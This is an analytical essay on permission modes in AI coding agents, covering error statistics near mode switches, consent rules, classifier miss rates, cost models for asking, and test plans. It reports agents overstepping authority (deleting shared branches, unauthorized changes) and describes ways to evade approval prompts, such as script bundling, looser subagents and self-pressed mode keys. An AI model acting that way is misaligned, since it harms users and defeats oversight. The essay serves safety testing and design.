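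If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio would be about 1.4 to 3.1, and chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. But errors tend to cluster. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found that the chance of a problem was 52% if the previous session in the same project had one, and 34% if it didn't. If ten of the 30 errors near mode changes came from one session, leaving them out would lower the ratio to about 1.4.

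A larger sample would reduce that uncertainty, but the ratio could still mislead because people don't switch modes at random. The next table divides the same invented data into difficult and routine sessions.

| Sessions | Calls near a switch | Errors near a switch | Calls elsewhere | Errors elsewhere | Errors per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 25,000 | 25 | 100,000 | 100 | 1.0 in both places |
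| Routine | 25,000 | 5 | 850,000 | 170 | 0.2 in both places |
| All | 50,000 | 30 | 950,000 | 270 | 0.60 near a switch, 0.28 elsewhere |

Within each kind of session, errors are no more common near a switch than elsewhere. The ratio of 2.1 appears only because half the calls near a switch come from difficult sessions, compared with about a tenth of the other calls. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here the difficulty of the work, affects both how often people switch and how often errors occur.

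### Why switches and trouble come together

This pattern probably occurs in practice. Some developers leave auto mode when they start work on production systems, where a mistake does more damage. Others switch because the agent has already done something wrong. Claude Code's automatic fallback adds to the effect because it is triggered by repeated blocks.

Some risky actions require a mode change. For example, the agent can send secrets to an outside destination only after the user leaves auto mode, so it may send them right after the change even when the user knows which mode is on.

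The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A user who approves a few commands, finds them harmless and then switches to auto mode is switching when the work looks safe. If many people do this, the actions after a switch will be easier than average, which could hide a real increase in mode errors in the totals.

Users who switch often may also differ from those who rarely do. Experienced Claude Code users, for instance, interrupt the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic figures reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Comparing frequent switchers with infrequent ones could easily measure experience instead of the effect of switching.

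Comparing error rates within each session removes many of these differences, because the user, the project and usually the model stay the same. The researcher compares the error rate near the switches with the rate in the rest of the same session, then combines the results across sessions. In the invented data, this would give a ratio of about 1 and show that the 2.1 is an artefact.

Comparing calls within a session doesn't fully isolate the effect of a switch, because the work can become harder partway through and prompt the user to switch. Separating the calls before a switch from those after it would help. If 18 of the 30 errors came before the switch, the switch can't have caused them, though they may have prompted the user to make it. A researcher could also compare similar actions, such as deployments soon after a switch and other deployments in the same session.

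Switches unrelated to the task would give better evidence. When an administrator turns off auto mode for a whole company, sessions leave it at whatever point their work has reached. If errors increased just after that moment but not just before it, the difficulty of the work would be hard to accept as the explanation.

A study that counts only the errors users complain about is more likely to count the same mistake after a switch to manual mode than after a switch to auto. A user who has just switched to manual is probably watching closely, while one who has just switched to auto may have left the desk. Studies also need to treat refused commands consistently, because the same bad command may run in one mode and be refused at an approval prompt in another. Counting only completed actions would make the agent look less error-prone in the stricter mode.

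### Studies of real sessions

No published log study appears to have compared errors near mode changes with errors elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions in manual and auto mode didn't measure how close the harmful actions were to a switch.

Tang and colleagues used a method close to what would be needed to answer this question. They used a language model to find moments when a developer corrected or objected to the agent, then a second pass to discard claims that the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 10%, it had gone beyond the request, for example by treating a question as permission to change code. Both could be signs of a mode error, but they didn't break down their results by permission mode.

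The data for such a study may already exist. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions with 2 million tool calls. The paper compares "coding modes", but these describe how much of the final code the agent wrote, not what it could do without asking. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. According to Pearce's *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line*, Claude Code's session files include entries for the permission mode. If the public copies retain those entries, researchers could find where the mode changed.

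Companies could also study their own developers using the log of mode changes that Claude Code can export. According to Elastic's *Claude Code*, a guide to one monitoring tool, Claude Code logs what triggered each change, each permission decision, and where that decision came from. These records don't show which mode the user thought was on, so a researcher would have to infer mode errors from what the user did next or ask the user soon afterwards.

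How a study defines an error would matter a great deal. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. Tang and colleagues found only about five well-supported problems per 100 user turns in terminal sessions, some of which came from an earlier version of the same collection. A ninefold difference between definitions could easily hide a twofold effect of switching, so a study should check whether its result holds under more than one definition.

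Two million tool calls would probably be enough to detect a doubling of ordinary errors. At the rates in the invented example, those calls would include about 60 errors near mode changes.

Serious damage is much rarer. Tang and colleagues found only 11 episodes with damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of them the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority. If 5% of tool calls were near a switch, we would expect about half an episode there by chance, or about one if switching doubled the risk. Only a company with records of far more sessions could detect that difference.

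## What an agent should do when its mode or authority is unclear

An agent in the middle of a task has to choose its next action based on the text it has read, which may not make clear what the user has authorized. Asking interrupts the user, but guessing wrong can cause irreversible damage.

### Four ambiguous cases

Suppose a developer asks an agent to replace a web shop's login system. The agent proposes to rewrite the login code, delete the database table the old system used, and release the new version to customers. It ends its message with "Shall I start with the login code?" and the developer types "go ahead".

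The developer's reply might cover the whole plan or only the login code. The agent doesn't need to find out yet, because either reading allows it to rewrite the code, and the developer can undo the rewrite. It should ask before deleting the table, because the deletion is hard to reverse and the developer never mentioned it. One question can cover both the deletion and the release.

Suppose the session is in manual mode and the developer, tired of prompts, types "just do everything". That could mean "finish the whole plan" or "stop asking me". A chat message can't change the mode, so the harness keeps prompting. The agent can continue working and tell the developer which key changes the mode. It shouldn't avoid the prompts by other means, such as packing ten commands into one script that the developer approves with one click. If the developer typed "don't release before Friday" an hour earlier,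 it is also unclear whether "everything" cancels that instruction.

An approval can also remain in the conversation after the task it was for has changed. Suppose the developer approves a release in the morning that changes the wording on one page. By the afternoon, the release also changes how the shop stores passwords. The developer approved only the wording change, so the agent should describe what has changed and ask again.

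Suppose the main agent starts a subagent with the instruction "The user has agreed to delete the old table." The developer may have agreed to this, or the main agent may have inferred it from "go ahead". The subagent can't check because it has its own context. It can prepare the deletion and ask the main agent to confirm with the developer. A harness could avoid some of these questions by passing on the developer's exact words with the task.

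### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the update was made because models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec describes a goal, and OpenAI concedes in it that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

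An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's messages to the model, the developer's messages and the user's. Text from a tool or the model itself has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it some. If two messages of the same rank conflict, the later one applies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the versions and finds this ranking essentially unchanged.

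When the mode changes, Codex adds a new description of the agent's permissions but leaves the old one in the conversation. Under the rule about later messages, the model should follow the new one. The same rule makes "just do everything" harder to interpret, because the same person said it after "don't release before Friday", so it could cancel that limit. But OpenAI also wants models to follow the intent behind an instruction, and to assume that earlier context still matters when they can't tell whether the user has changed the subject. On that reading, the Friday limit stands until the developer lifts it.

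According to Mowshowitz, the current version adds that the model should satisfy every plausible reading of an ambiguous request if it can. It should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. It also must not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. That would rule out both the ten-command script and starting a subagent in a looser mode to avoid the prompts.

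Under another rule in the new version, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or test. The rule is aimed at guesses like the one the PocketOS agent described after the deletion, although that agent ran on a Claude model, which OpenAI's rules don't cover.

OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling side effects from the highest rank, which nobody can override, to the user's rank. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports an AI model's assessment that it changes little in practice. Users can override principles at this rank, but only explicitly. An instruction like "Just do everything" doesn't mention side effects, so an agent would be wrong to treat it as permission to ignore them.

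Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is its constitution for Claude. According to Mowshowitz, the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while the Spec sets out principles and rules of action. Anthropic's published rules for how auto mode's permission classifier should interpret consent are easier to compare with OpenAI's. Under these rules, the user's request establishes what is authorized, and anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them, and the question "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction.

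For some actions, the user has to name the consequence as well as the action. According to Anthropic's September 2026 documentation, the classifier blocks the agent from committing and pushing a change to an automated workflow that would send a secret to a new destination when it runs, even if the user asked for the commit and push, unless the user also named that effect. On a shared computing cluster, it blocks commands that reach beyond the resource the user named.

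| | OpenAI, for its models | Anthropic, for its classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of a request | Follow both the wording and the intent | Count only what the user's messages establish |
| Irreversible actions | Take extra care, and treat side effects as real | Block many by default, some until the user names the target or effect |
| Confirmation | Clarify when needed, or offer a safer alternative | Block the action and let the agent look for a safer way |
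| Relayed approval | Give no authority to text from models or tools, unless a higher instruction grants it | Compare a subagent's task with the user's own messages before it starts |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on scope differ. In March 2026, OpenAI said agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Anthropic's classifier treats those filled-in details as unauthorized. Both approaches can be reasonable, because an agent that never filled in a detail would be useless, and the classifier mostly reviews actions that could do damage. But an agent that decides for itself which branches count as "old" could believe it was following OpenAI's approach and still do what Anthropic's rules are meant to prevent.

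OpenAI's rule on relayed approvals has a gap because a message's authority depends on its role, such as "user" or "tool", and the application assigns that role. Claude Code passes the main agent's instruction to a subagent as a user message. If a harness did the same with an OpenAI model, the sentence "The user has agreed" would carry a user's authority even though a model wrote it. OpenAI acknowledges the related limit that a model used through its API can't determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

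Anthropic's check before a subagent starts covers this case better because the classifier still has the user's messages. Since version 2.1.222, the classifier has also reviewed messages between agents in auto mode, and in plan mode when it is reviewing commands.

### How models misread consent

Several examples in Anthropic's internal log of agents overstepping begin with a vague request. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", the agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

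Most of the classifier's misses at launch were also mistakes about consent. Besides relying on vague requests, it sometimes treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic commented that "one approval isn't a pattern".

Many of these errors seem to come from the classifier's reasoning stage. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of real overreach, while both stages together missed 17%, so most of the misses were actions that the first stage had flagged and the second had cleared. Reasoning may give a model more opportunity to find something that resembles approval. However, the first stage is also designed to be more cautious, so it would probably have missed fewer anyway. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

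*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reviewing models can tell when an action is authorized. Each of its 50 scenarios places one fixed operation, such as a refund, in four contexts that differ only in the evidence of permission. The operation is authorized in two contexts and forbidden in the other two. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee has authority to issue it, and forbidden after the company withdraws that authority. A reviewer that always allows or always blocks refunds therefore gets half the answers wrong.

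Three security specialists labelled the 200 contexts independently and agreed on 186. Jing and colleagues then used 160 contexts, half of them authorized, to test eight reviewing systems. Qwen3.5-27B, a general open model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges text against a written policy, made no mistakes. Three others each allowed 6 to 17 forbidden operations and refused 8 to 15 authorized ones. Qwen3Guard let every authorized operation through, but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. It looks for harmful content, which gives it little basis for refusing an operation such as a refund.

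Not all the perfect scores held up on a harder test with 1,215 requests from public examples of formal access rules. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of these, but gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly refused 174 of 767 authorized requests. Qwen3.5-27B approved only one forbidden request, in which a person who owned a document wanted to view the folder above it. The model treated permission for a part as permission for the whole, and an agent could make the same mistake when a user says "go ahead".

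A system can also block forbidden actions for reasons unrelated to consent. When Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a detailed structured review, the software often couldn't read the output and blocked the operation. In one run, this setup blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 were blocked because the output was unreadable and only 22 because the model correctly refused. It also allowed only 10 of the 80 authorized operations. Forcing the output into a fixed format raised the number of authorized operations allowed to 71, and all the forbidden ones were still blocked.

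Each of Jing and colleagues' scenarios included the policy and a written record of who had permission, which a coding session rarely has. They didn't test Claude Code's classifier or Codex's Auto-review. Their results suggest that a capable model can apply clear evidence of permission. But the failures Anthropic describes come from unclear evidence, and a better reviewing model can't supply information the user never gave.

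### When a question is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help decide when to ask. Let p be the probability that the user has authorized an action, H the harm if they haven't, and c the cost of asking. Acting without asking has an expected harm of (1 − p)H. If users always answer correctly, asking costs only c, so the agent should ask when

(1 − p)H > c

Suppose the agent is 95% sure and a question costs $2, about a minute of a developer's time at $120 an hour.

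- If the possible harm is $20, the expected harm is 0.05 × $20 = $1. That is less than $2, so the agent should act.
- If the possible harm is $200, the expected harm is 0.05 × $200 = $10, so it should ask.

Users don't always answer correctly, though. If d is the share of unauthorized actions that the user refuses, a question prevents only d(1 − p)H of expected harm. In Anthropic's study, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, a question about the $200 action prevents $1.36 of expected harm (0.136 × $10) and costs $2, so it is no longer worth asking.

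This doesn't mean the agent should act freely. The table compares the options for the $200 action, assuming that a backup costs $0.10 to make and reduces the possible harm to $5.

| Option | Cost of the safeguard | Expected harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Ask a user who catches everything | $2.00 | $0 | $2.00 |
| Ask a user who catches 13.6% | $2.00 | $8.64 | $10.64 |
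| Make a backup, then act | $0.10 | $0.25 | $0.35 |

Asking an inattentive user is slightly worse than acting without asking, but both are much worse than making the action reversible. If the action can't be made reversible, as with sending an email, the agent could save a draft for the user to send.

Adding another reviewing model can also help, but only if it catches errors the first one misses. Jing and colleagues tested combinations of reviewers in which every reviewer had to approve a request. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to the weaker Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and blocked only 8 more authorized requests. Adding the weaker model to the stronger one removed no wrong approvals and blocked 109 more authorized requests.

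When the potential harm is very large, even a poor reviewer is worth asking. If the agent might destroy $100,000 worth of data and the expected harm is $5,000, asking prevents 0.136 × $5,000 = $680 of that harm. The other $4,320 remains, so the agent also needs another safeguard.

Users can do much better than 13.6%. Yan's participants reached 60% when they answered every prompt, in plain language. At that rate, a question about the $200 action prevents $6 of harm and is worth asking. Whether the agent should ask may therefore depend on how it asks. "Do you mean only your local branches, or the shared ones too?" is probably better than a prompt showing a delete command, because the user can't answer it with a reflexive "yes".

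The least reliable number is p, because the agent has to estimate it, and in most of the mistakes in Anthropic's log a model was too confident of the user's consent. If p is really 80% instead of 95%, the expected harm of the $20 action is $4 and the agent should have asked. For the $200 action, even with a perfectly attentive user, the agent would have to be more than 99% sure before it could skip the question, and a vague request can hardly justify that much confidence.

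Asking also causes more delay at some times than at others. If the user is asleep, an agent that stops all work to ask a question may be idle all night. It can instead set the risky step aside, finish whatever doesn't depend on it, and leave the question for the morning.

### Tighter modes at once, looser modes on a clear signal

An agent can also be unsure whether the mode has changed. It might read "let's be careful from here on" or "you don't need to check with me any more", or find a file note about what it is allowed to do. The same calculation supports treating signs of a tighter mode differently from signs of a looser one.

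In the earlier example of the $200 action and the $2 question, assume the user answers correctly. If the agent ignores a real switch to a tighter mode, it risks $200 of harm, but if it obeys a false one, it wastes only $2 on a question. It should therefore ask before acting if there is more than a 1% chance that the switch is real. For a switch to a looser mode, ignoring a real switch wastes $2 and obeying a false one risks $200, so the agent should stop asking only if it is more than 99% sure that the switch is real.

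The agent should therefore accept a tighter mode at once, but accept a looser one only on a clear signal from someone entitled to give it. For a coding agent, the signal is clearest when the user or an administrator changes the mode setting in the harness. A sentence on a web page or in another agent's message isn't enough.

Some of Claude Code's controls already work this way. According to Anthropic's September documentation, a user who follows a session from a phone can switch it to manual, accept edits or plan mode, but not to auto or bypass. A project's settings file can start terminal sessions in plan mode but not in bypass. The protection is incomplete because the file can also choose accept edits mode. That choice overrides the user's own settings, so someone who prefers manual mode could open a downloaded project and find that the agent edits files without asking.

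Anthropic also tries to stop the agent from loosening its own restrictions. In auto mode, the classifier blocks changes to the agent's permission settings. It also blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to the terminal window running Claude Code, since the agent could otherwise press Shift+Tab itself.

An agent should accept a switch to a more restrictive mode immediately, but it may need to keep working until it reaches a safe stopping point. For example, if it is halfway through moving a shop's customer records to a new database, abandoning the job could leave the shop unable to take orders. The agent should pause at the next safe point, explain what is unfinished, and ask how to proceed.

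The rule could also let attackers stall an agent by hiding "stop and ask the user" in web pages. Under OpenAI's ranking, such text has no authority, so it can't change the mode, but it can still be useful information. For example, a comment reading "generated file, do not edit" is a good reason to check before editing, whoever wrote it.

It isn't always obvious which of two modes is stricter. Switching Claude Code from auto to manual, for example, can restore saved rules that let scripts run without review. An agent that notices the switch should be more careful with scripts, even though the harness now restricts them less.

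### The objection that questions drive users to bypass mode

An agent that asks whenever it is unsure may be less safe overall, because users who tire of the questions can turn on bypass mode, which removes every check. Jing and colleagues raise the same concern about reviewers that wrongly refuse authorized actions, since frustrated users may disable the reviewer or grant broader permissions.

The calculation can include this risk in the cost of asking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one question in a thousand leads a user to adopt bypass mode, and that this adds $5,000 of expected harm over the following months. That raises the cost of each question by $5, to $7. At 95% confidence and with a perfectly attentive user, the agent should ask only when the possible harm is above $140, compared with $40 before. The $200 action still justifies a question, but actions with possible harm between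 $40 and $140 no longer do.

The objection therefore supports asking fewer questions, but it is a weak reason to guess when a mistake could cause serious harm. An agent can ask less often by doing the reversible work first and then asking about the remaining steps together. It can also choose the narrower reading of its instructions and report what it did: "I deleted the old branches on your computer and left the shared ones alone." The user can reply in a few seconds if they wanted the shared branches deleted too, and nothing on the shared server is lost if they didn't.

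Auto mode also reduces interruptions by letting the agent keep working after a block, with an instruction not to work around it. A mistaken block therefore usually means the agent has to try once more, without taking any of the user's time. This is Anthropic's main reason for considering such mistakes tolerable.

However, blocking an action can't correct the agent's misunderstanding of the task, and auto mode discourages the clarifying questions that could. If a user says "clean up old branches" and means only the local ones, the classifier can stop the agent from deleting shared branches, but the agent may still believe the user wants them deleted. Asking which branches the user meant would correct that belief and probably annoy the user less than a series of approval prompts.

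## How to test mode changes

A good plan tests the model separately from the ordinary software around it. The model determines whether an agent asks a sensible question, but that software mostly determines whether a forbidden command runs after a switch, and developers can test it far more thoroughly and with far less effort. The plan also has to include the user, who may be mistaken about the mode even when the harness switches correctly.

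### Six properties to check

| Property | Example test |
|---|---|
| No newly forbidden action starts after a switch to a stricter mode | Switch from auto to manual just before the agent requests a push. A prompt should appear. |
| The label matches the enforced mode | Read the label on every screen, then attempt an action that the modes handle differently. |
| Refused actions stay refused | Refuse a push, switch to another mode and back, and request the same push again. |
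| Rules that were set aside return correctly | Save a rule allowing Python, then run a script before, during and after auto mode. |
| Subagents follow the change | Start a subagent, switch the main session, and have the subagent attempt an edit. |
| The agent describes its mode correctly | Ask the agent whether it can push without approval, and compare the answer with the harness's setting. |

An action is newly forbidden if the old mode would have run it without asking and the new mode would refuse it or ask the user first. The test should record when the user pressed the key, when the label changed, and when the last action started under the old mode. If an action starts under the old mode after the label changes, the harness fails the test. A command already running needs a separate test, like Khan's tests of pauses and cancellation.

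Developers should write down how long a refusal lasts before they test it. The right rule is unclear, because a user who refuses a push and then switches to auto mode may have changed their mind or may have forgotten about the push. The safest rule is that a refusal applies until the user withdraws it.

One case worth testing in Claude Code is a mode change after the classifier refuses a connection to a network host. According to Anthropic's September documentation, such a refusal in a terminal session normally lasts for the rest of the turn, but changing the mode discards it. If the user switches from auto to manual and back, the classifier has to judge the same connection again and may reach a different answer. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AJAR*, ran the same thousands of calls through auto mode three times, and any two runs agreed on only about 95% to 96% of the verdicts.

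For stored rules, "correctly" means that exactly the same rules return. The test should also check what the user is told.

Subagents need their own tests because limits are easily lost when agents delegate work. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, describes tasks in which every handoff preserves the goal, but the user's limits weaken and then disappear. After a mode change, a subagent may also have instructions that predate the new limit.

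Ordinary code can confirm that the harness sent the model an accurate description of its mode. Testing whether the agent then answers questions about that mode correctly requires running the model.

### Comparing the software with what a user believes

In model checking, a program explores every state a system can reach and reports any that break a stated rule. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applied this technique to an autopilot. Rushby wrote one state machine for the autopilot and a simpler one for what a pilot might believe about it. The program ran both through the same events in every possible order, looking for a point where they disagreed.

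The example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One captain had to climb to 5,000 feet and armed altitude capture, a setting that makes the aircraft level off at a chosen height. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot started to level off and automatically disarmed the setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which cancelled the levelling off. Nothing now limited the climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm."

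Rushby's imagined pilot believes that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot disarms it. The program took 0.24 seconds to find a case where this belief is false, in which the pilot arms capture, the aircraft approaches the altitude, and the pilot then selects a climb rate.

Other researchers had found the fault by hand and proposed a repair. When Rushby added the repair to the model, the program found a new disagreement, in which telling the autopilot to hold its current altitude disarmed capture without the pilot expecting it. Fixing that one exposed a third. The version that passed had only seven states, so even a tiny system can be hard to repair by inspection. Rushby built the model to explain the method and doesn't claim that it matches the real autopilot.

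Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief flip at random. This caused many failures, which disappeared when Rushby added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. A display can also leave out information the operator needs. Degani and Heymann, whom Rushby cites, studied an autopilot that doesn't give pilots enough information to predict the results of some of their own actions.

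The method tests only beliefs that somebody thought to write down, and it doesn't cover lapses of attention. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that it is still hard to extract an accurate mental model from a real operator.

### An example with plan, manual and auto modes

In a simplified agent based on Claude Code, one key cycles from auto to manual to plan and back to auto. The agent has Claude Code's fallback, which pauses auto mode after three blocks in a row and resumes it once the user approves an action.

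Suppose the user believes the following:

- The key moves the session to the next mode.
- Approving a plan starts the mode named in the answer.
- An approval prompt for a command means that manual mode is on.
- Answering "Yes" to that prompt doesn't change the mode.

Someone who has mostly used manual mode may reasonably expect a prompt before the next push. The test should check that whenever the user expects this prompt, the harness will show it.

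| Event | Actual state | User's belief | What happens to the next push | What the user expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session starts | Auto | Auto | Classifier reviews it | Classifier reviews it |
| Classifier blocks a third action in a row | Auto, paused | Manual | Prompt | Prompt |
| User approves the action | Auto | Manual | Classifier reviews it | Prompt |

The rule fails after two events. The software's four states and the user's three possible beliefs make 12 combinations, of which seven can occur under these rules. Only the one in the last row breaks the rule. The false belief also affects the next switch. A user who thinks the session is in manual mode and wants auto back will press the key twice, but the session is already in auto, so the presses take it to manual and then to plan.

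One repair is to leave the session in manual mode after the fallback until the user changes it. In this small model, the user's belief would then always match the software's actual mode. But leaving auto mode also restores broad allow rules, so Python scripts could run without review just after the classifier had blocked three actions in a row. This problem won't appear in the model until it includes a variable for whether those rules are active. A better repair would show prompts but keep the broad rules set aside until the user chooses a mode.

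Rushby treats a pilot's mistaken belief about the mode as harmless if the pilot corrects it from the display before doing anything. That is too lenient for an agent that keeps working while the user does nothing. The user's belief has to match the agent's actual mode before every tool call as well as after every key press.

### Counting the cases

A model of the design doesn't show that the finished software follows it, so the harness needs tests too. With six modes, a session can start in any of six and move to any of the other five, which gives 30 ordered changes. Each can happen at four moments:

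- The agent is idle.
- The model is generating its next message.
- A tool call is waiting for a decision.
- A tool call is running.

That makes 120 cases. The action under test can come from the main agent or a subagent, which doubles the total to 240.

In Claude Code, a user can't enter don't ask mode during a session, so testers can leave out the five changes into that mode, or 40 cases. They could also drop the five changes out of it, since nobody is normally there to make them, which would leave 160 cases.

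Enabling bypass mode at launch also weakens plan mode, so the six changes between plan and manual, accept edits or auto need testing in sessions launched with bypass enabled and in sessions launched without it. That adds 48 cases, for a total of 208.

Each case needs an action that the two modes handle differently, or the test can't detect a failure. For example, a file edit would distinguish manual mode from accept edits mode, but a push wouldn't, because both modes prompt for it. Running three actions in every case (a file edit, a Python script covered by a saved rule, and a push) gives 624 tests, which would take 52 minutes at five seconds each.

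The matrix covers single changes between named modes, so it leaves out automatic fallback, an administrator turning off auto mode, and faults that appear only after two switches, such as the discarded network refusal. Testers have to add those separately. Model checking is useful for choosing which longer sequences to test, since it can explore them with almost no effort.

### Why enforcement tests should not need a model

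Suppose a tester runs a real agent through one mode change 300 times and nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 300 clean runs would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 1% of switches fail, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is about 5%. After 300 runs without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 switches would still go undetected in 300 runs about 74% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Testing all 208 cases to the 1% limit would take 62,400 runs, at 300 per case.

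The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the tester runs 30 tasks ten times each, and each task always gives the same result, the tester has only 30 observations, and the limit is about 10%. Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 tests from 97 tasks, but calculated their margins of error by resampling tasks, because one wrong policy can affect every test of a task.

To test enforcement, a developer can replace the model with a short program that sends prepared tool calls, and the classifier with another that returns a chosen verdict after a chosen delay. The developer can then switch modes a few milliseconds before the verdict arrives, and again a few milliseconds after. With a real model, it might take thousands of runs to hit that moment by chance. If the harness always behaves the same way under the same timing, one run is enough to test each case.

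Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran a similar check before starting each agent in a security-restricted environment. Their software tried forbidden operations directly, tried to bypass the limits through nested shells and child processes, and checked that permitted operations still worked. If a required check failed, they discarded the attempt and started again, so a broken restriction couldn't count as an agent's mistake. A mode-change test could run the same three kinds of check just after each switch.

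### Paired trials for the agent's behaviour

Some questions need a real model, such as whether the model follows a restriction stated in its instructions or understands an ambiguous reply. The fairest comparison is to give the agent the same task twice and change one thing. Ideally, the tester saves the session just before the change and continues it both ways, so the two runs have the same history.

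| What differs | First run | Second run | Violation | Needless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A switch | The session stays in auto mode | The user switches to plan mode, enforced only by instructions | The agent edits a file in plan mode | It asks whether it may read one |
| An ambiguous message | "Go ahead with the login code" | "Go ahead" | It deletes the old database table | It asks before rewriting code that the user can easily restore |
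| Context compaction | The full conversation remains | The harness summarises it after the user says "don't deploy until I've reviewed this" | It deploys before the review | It asks whether it may run local tests |

In the compaction trial, the tester should keep the summary. If the agent deploys, the tester can use it to check whether compaction dropped the limit or the model failed to follow it. Nobody could determine which had happened in the OpenClaw inbox case.

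Santos-Grueiro compared runs with and without a notice that the situation had changed. In some pairs of runs, the model had responded identically up to that point. Among these pairs, 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 20 runs without a notice ended in an unauthorized change, and none of the 20 with a notice did. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the count fell from 29 of 34 without a notice to none with one.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. If the notice had no effect, each of those 17 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 17 going the same way, in either direction, would be about 1 in 65,000. For a small study to reach the usual 5% threshold on this test, at least six pairs have to differ, all in the same direction. If a switch changes the outcome in a tenth of tasks, a tester would need about 60 tasks to expect six such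 pairs.

Santos-Grueiro also tried replacing the notice with a tool that agents could use to check the current status. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked it in only 12 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 30 to 22. A harness should therefore notify the model of a mode change rather than rely on it to check.

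Repeated reminders are another condition to test. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent given different versions of a plan. Here a plan is a list of steps to follow, not a permission mode. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations. Compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder set of tasks, so a trial with only short, easy tasks would probably overstate an agent's compliance.

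Testers need to report violations and needless questions separately, because an agent that asks before everything would commit no violations but be nearly useless. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, pairs each suspicious case with a legitimate one that has the same goal but different permissions, so an agent that always stops fails the legitimate case. Violations also vary in severity. Sharma and colleagues weight them from 1 (a needless read that harms nobody) to 27 (an irreversible action involving other people or money).

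A task's ordinary score can't replace these counts. Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the first change in three customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Four models made the forbidden change in all 12 of their runs, and the benchmark still gave every run full credit because its scorer checks only the final database.

### Asking users which mode is on

Tests of the harness and the model can't show what people believe. In a user study, participants could work with an agent on a realistic task while the session changes mode in different ways, such as a key press, a plan approval or a fallback. At a randomly chosen moment, the screen goes blank and the participant answers two questions:

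- Which mode is on?
- If the agent tries to push now, what will happen?

The second question matters because a person can know a mode's name but misunderstand what it does, as the pilot of Asiana 214 did with the autothrottle's hold mode. The researcher compares both answers with the harness's record. Asking repeatedly would teach people to watch the label, so each participant should answer only once or twice. With 100 participants and 80% correct answers, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points.

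People's actions may differ from what they say, so the study should also record whether they leave the desk, approve a plan by accident or press the key too many times.

Participants' wrong answers can improve the model-checking test. If 15 of 100 participants think that a prompt after a fallback means manual mode, the developer has good reason to add that belief to the test. *Survey of Human Models* describes a similar proposal, in which researchers build a mental model from questionnaires and refine it to find the smallest safe one. Rushby suggests that if even the smallest safe model has many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably.

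### What current benchmarks measure

No published benchmark appears to change a user's permission mode during a task, though existing evaluations cover parts of the problem. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the conditions for permission can change while an agent works, and lists benchmark design as an open challenge.

*Permission Denied* measures how fixed restrictions affect agents' performance. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks under three levels of restriction, three times each. At the loosest level, the agent had full control of the machine. At the strictest, it had no administrator powers and could reach only approved websites and write to only a few folders. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they discovered them when commands failed.

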